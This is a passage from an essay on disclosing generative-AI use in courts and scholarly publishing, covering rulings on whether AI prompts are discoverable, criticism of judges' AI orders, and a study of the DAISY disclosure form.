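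Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell agreed with the Michigan court in March 2026, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026). Archie Morgan, who was suing a former employer without a lawyer, did not want to name his AI tool. The company wanted the name so it could check whether its confidential documents had gone somewhere unsafe. The judge held that work-product protection could cover Morgan's use of AI, but that he had to name any tool he had used with confidential information, because he had not shown how a name would reveal his strategy. Under this ruling, naming a tool is a very small burden on a litigant, and the prompts can stay private.

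The same order barred Morgan from putting the company's confidential information into mainstream tools such as the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He had complained that the company's law firm had its own AI systems. Both sides have to protect confidential documents, but a large firm can pay for a tool that isolates its data, while someone without a lawyer often can't.

These are all trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts. Someone who describes a legal problem to a chatbot today can't be sure whether an opponent will later read the conversation.

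### Experts

Experts have less protection than lawyers because the other side is entitled to test how they reached their opinions. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert is the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, whose research assistant used GPT-4o to pick out which of Shell's documents she should read. Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve".

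Shell asked for the prompts, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to produce them. He wrote that an expert's "methodology is fair ground for discovery", according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first federal decision of its kind.

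Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November 2026 and added a second reason. He held that the prompts were part of "the basis" for Oreskes's opinions, which Rule 26 requires an expert's report to include, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). On that reading, experts should disclose such prompts without being asked. The foundation has until 18 December to comply, but it told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, which would show how the team adjusted the sieve.

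The burden on the expert seems justified here. Shell can read every document Oreskes cites, but only the prompts and the list of selected documents can help it work out why she never saw the others.

### Does keeping a log make it easier to demand?

Judge Martínez-Olguín's rule requires lawyers to keep every prompt, although she held in *Tremblay* that prompts can be opinion work product. These positions are compatible because saving a prompt does not change whether the law protects it. The same is true of material saved under Magistrate Judge Kang's retention order.

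Saving prompts can lead to disputes, because an opponent can demand that the other side list the prompts it kept and justify withholding them. If a lawyer has 400 prompts from a case and needs a minute to decide whether each one reveals strategy, the review takes nearly seven hours. At $400 an hour, the client pays about $2,700, even if the court protects every prompt.

Deleting the log can be worse. People who expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert’s AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns that failing to preserve AI materials can lead a court to exclude an expert or tell the jury to count the missing materials against the company.

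The AI company may also have a copy. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was out of proportion to the needs of the case and gave too little weight to its users' privacy. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted chats and that a strict confidentiality order covers the chats that were included. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* reports that a judge in another case blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for one man's prompts, uploads and outputs. The losing side plans to appeal.

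So keeping a log and producing it on request is a reasonable compromise for lawyers. It adds little burden unless a dispute arises, and the usual protections still apply. But a verifier loses the chance to look before anything seems wrong. A judge who finds a fake case will know to ask for the log, but an omitted precedent or a biased classification may never give the judge a reason to ask. The verifier also has to rely on the author's own record, which may be incomplete.

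### Patients, manuscripts and unpublished ideas

Scientists have no equivalent of work-product protection, but many have promised confidentiality to others. A researcher who asks a model to extract diagnoses from 300 discharge notes puts each patient's history into a prompt, so publishing the prompts would expose the patients. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare disease, a small town and an admission date can together identify someone, and software that removes such details makes mistakes.

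Publishing the template solves much of this problem. The German survey study could print its prompt in full because the instructions and categories were the same for every answer. Someone checking the hospital study could read the instructions, try them on invented notes and see whether the model confuses a suspected diagnosis with a confirmed one. But they could not tell whether a particular patient's notes were incomplete or wrongly copied without access to the real records.

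A manuscript under review is confidential, so a referee who pastes it into a public chatbot may have broken the journal's rules even if they disclose it. Publishing the prompt would then expose the manuscript to everyone. A private note to the editor naming the tool is more useful, since the editor needs to know where the manuscript went.

Unpublished ideas are harder to separate from the record. A month of conversation with an AI about one paper may include the plan for the next one, a half-formed objection to a colleague's theory and a compound that the university hopes to patent. In many countries, publicly describing an invention before applying for a patent can destroy the right to one. A company that supplied data may also regard the prompt as a trade secret. Researchers can cut such passages, but readers then have to trust that they didn't also cut failed attempts. Reporting the number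 of attempts and the rule for choosing among them would help without revealing the ideas.

### The argument against special AI orders

Judges can impose burdens before anyone discloses a prompt. Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, computer science professors at the University of Waterloo, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, argued in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023) that individual judges' AI orders were mostly redundant. They pointed out that Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, that Rule 26(g) does much the same for the exchange of evidence, and that the professional rules require competence, honesty and confidentiality. Lawyers who ignore those duties risk sanctions, public humiliation and the loss of their licences, so another order seemed unlikely to deter them.

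Grossman and colleagues also objected that judges' disclosure requirements were inconsistent. Within a few days in June 2023, Judge Michael Baylson required lawyers to disclose the use of any kind of AI, while Judge Stephen Vaden required the program's name, the passages it drafted and a certification that no confidential business information had leaked. A lawyer who used Grammarly, or a legal database with AI search, would have to work out what each judge meant. Grossman and colleagues expected cautious lawyers to avoid useful tools, and thought this would most hurt people who could not afford a lawyer. They preferred court-wide rules adopted after public comment, or just a notice explaining the risks.

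Much of this has since persuaded courts. New York and Florida both complained about a patchwork of orders, and Judge Fuentes withdrew his order. The Northern District of Texas adopted a court-wide rule, as recommended, but the rule requires disclosure.

The argument about deterrence has held up less well. Rule 11 was in force throughout the sharp rise in cases on Charlotin's list, so it did not deter everyone, although it may have prevented many errors. Disclosure orders are also not entirely redundant, because a judge can punish a missing notice without finding any fake cases.

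I found little evidence that the orders have deterred many people from using AI. AI-written complaints have become much more common, and people without lawyers account for most of the American cases on Charlotin's list, though a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. A one-line notice probably deters few people, but an order to keep every prompt and describe every check is a burden for someone handling a case alone after work.

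Grossman and colleagues also asked when a reporting requirement begins to infringe on work product. *Morgan* and *Tremblay* suggest that the line falls somewhere between naming the tool and disclosing the prompts. Neither ruling settles whether requiring a description of what the AI drafted would cross that line.

### Authors writing in a second language

A researcher who is less fluent in English and has a model smooth 80 paragraphs of a philosophy paper might have 80 prompts to put in an appendix for the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, while a fluent colleague with equally good arguments can have nothing to disclose. The less fluent researcher does more paperwork, may lose readers' trust by disclosing the AI use, and runs a higher risk of rejection at that journal.

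Not disclosing AI use also carries risk. Grossman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a detector wrongly identified writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated because they used smaller vocabularies and simpler sentences. An author could therefore be falsely accused of using AI.

Exempting language help from disclosure, as JAMA does for grammar checks, removes most of the burden, but readers are no longer warned that a model may have changed what a sentence claims. Authors could address that risk with little effort by keeping the draft they wrote before the model edited it. An editor who doubted a sentence could then compare the two versions without reading any prompts.

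### Private review and proportionate disclosure

A judge can read disputed documents in private and decide which parts, if any, the opponent should see. Journal editors could do the same with a log that contains patient data or an unpublished idea. This protects the confidential material, but the reviewer usually knows less than the person who asked for the record. Shell's lawyers might notice that a prompt left out a storage tank's old name, which a judge would probably miss. Few editors have time to read thousands of steps. Giving the log to the other side's expert under a confidentiality order allows more thorough checking, though the public still can't see the log.

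Another way to reduce the work of disclosure is to disclose more when the AI use matters more, as Planetary Research does. But authors have to judge the importance themselves, often before they know where the errors are. In the Connecticut case, filtering documents determined what the expert read, though the task may sound clerical.

For filtering, a measured error rate like the one agreed in *James v. Cerebras Systems* could replace much of the record. Suppose a model sorts 40,000 documents and discards 38,500. The expert reads a random 300 of the discarded documents and finds nothing relevant. At 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 1 per cent of the discards, or 385 documents, are relevant. An opponent can judge the filter's performance better from this figure than from the prompt, and the figure reveals no strategy. But the opponent can't see from it why the model missed a document,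 and a missed document could be the most important in the case.

### Forms and logs

Software can reduce the time authors spend on disclosure. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* tested an online form that generates a disclosure statement from authors' answers about how much AI helped with six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading. The form also covers what material they gave the AI and what safeguards they used, so authors can report that they gave the AI only draft text without printing that text. The designers estimate that the form takes 5 to 10 minutes.

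Thirty-one researchers each chose a paper they had helped to write and wrote a disclosure for it unaided. They then generated a second disclosure with the DAISY form and could edit the result. On average, the unaided disclosures contained 1.90 of six items that publishers commonly request, and the form's automatic disclosures contained 4.42.

| Item | Statements written unaided | DAISY's automatic statements |
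|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% |
| Extent of AI help | 13% | 74% |
| Authors' responsibility | 16% | 81% |

The improvement is unsurprising, since the form asked for the missing items and everyone used it second, after practising. Authors also did not seem to mind saying more. They rated their comfort with submitting the statement they wrote unaided at 6.7 out of 10, the automatic version at 7.2 and the edited version at 8.0, although the differences were not statistically significant. Fifteen preferred the edited version, nine their own statement and seven the automatic one.

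One example suggests that the DAISY form can make a disclosure more accurate as well as more complete. An author's first statement reported using ChatGPT for grammar and said the authors had written all the content. With DAISY, the author reported that ChatGPT had also drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables. Readers of the first statement would have had no reason to check the figures.

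A reader still has only the author's word and no prompts to examine. The form's categories also affect what people report. The form had no category for searching the literature, and only three authors added one, so others may have left out this use, which can cause a paper to miss contrary evidence. Several participants said they would rather have their usual chatbot write the statement, but a chatbot generally has no record of everything the author did.

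With logging tools, writers don't have to rely on memory to report how they used AI. In an experiment cited in the DAISY study, people who had written partly with AI often couldn't say correctly a week later which ideas and sentences were their own. Participants who helped to design DAISY suggested software that would record AI use as it happened, compare it with the finished manuscript and draft the disclosure. Grammarly already offers a tool, Authorship, that labels the text in a document as typed, pasted or AI-generated.

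A log records only what passes through it, so an author who asks ChatGPT on a phone and retypes the answer will appear to have written it. Complete logging also creates a privacy risk, because it collects patient details, half-formed ideas and the author's working habits in one place. One DAISY participant wanted disclosure to remain a "trust space", and others worried about monitoring. Keeping the log on the author's own computer and publishing only a summary would ease those worries, but readers would then have to trust the summary unless an editor or court asked for the full log.
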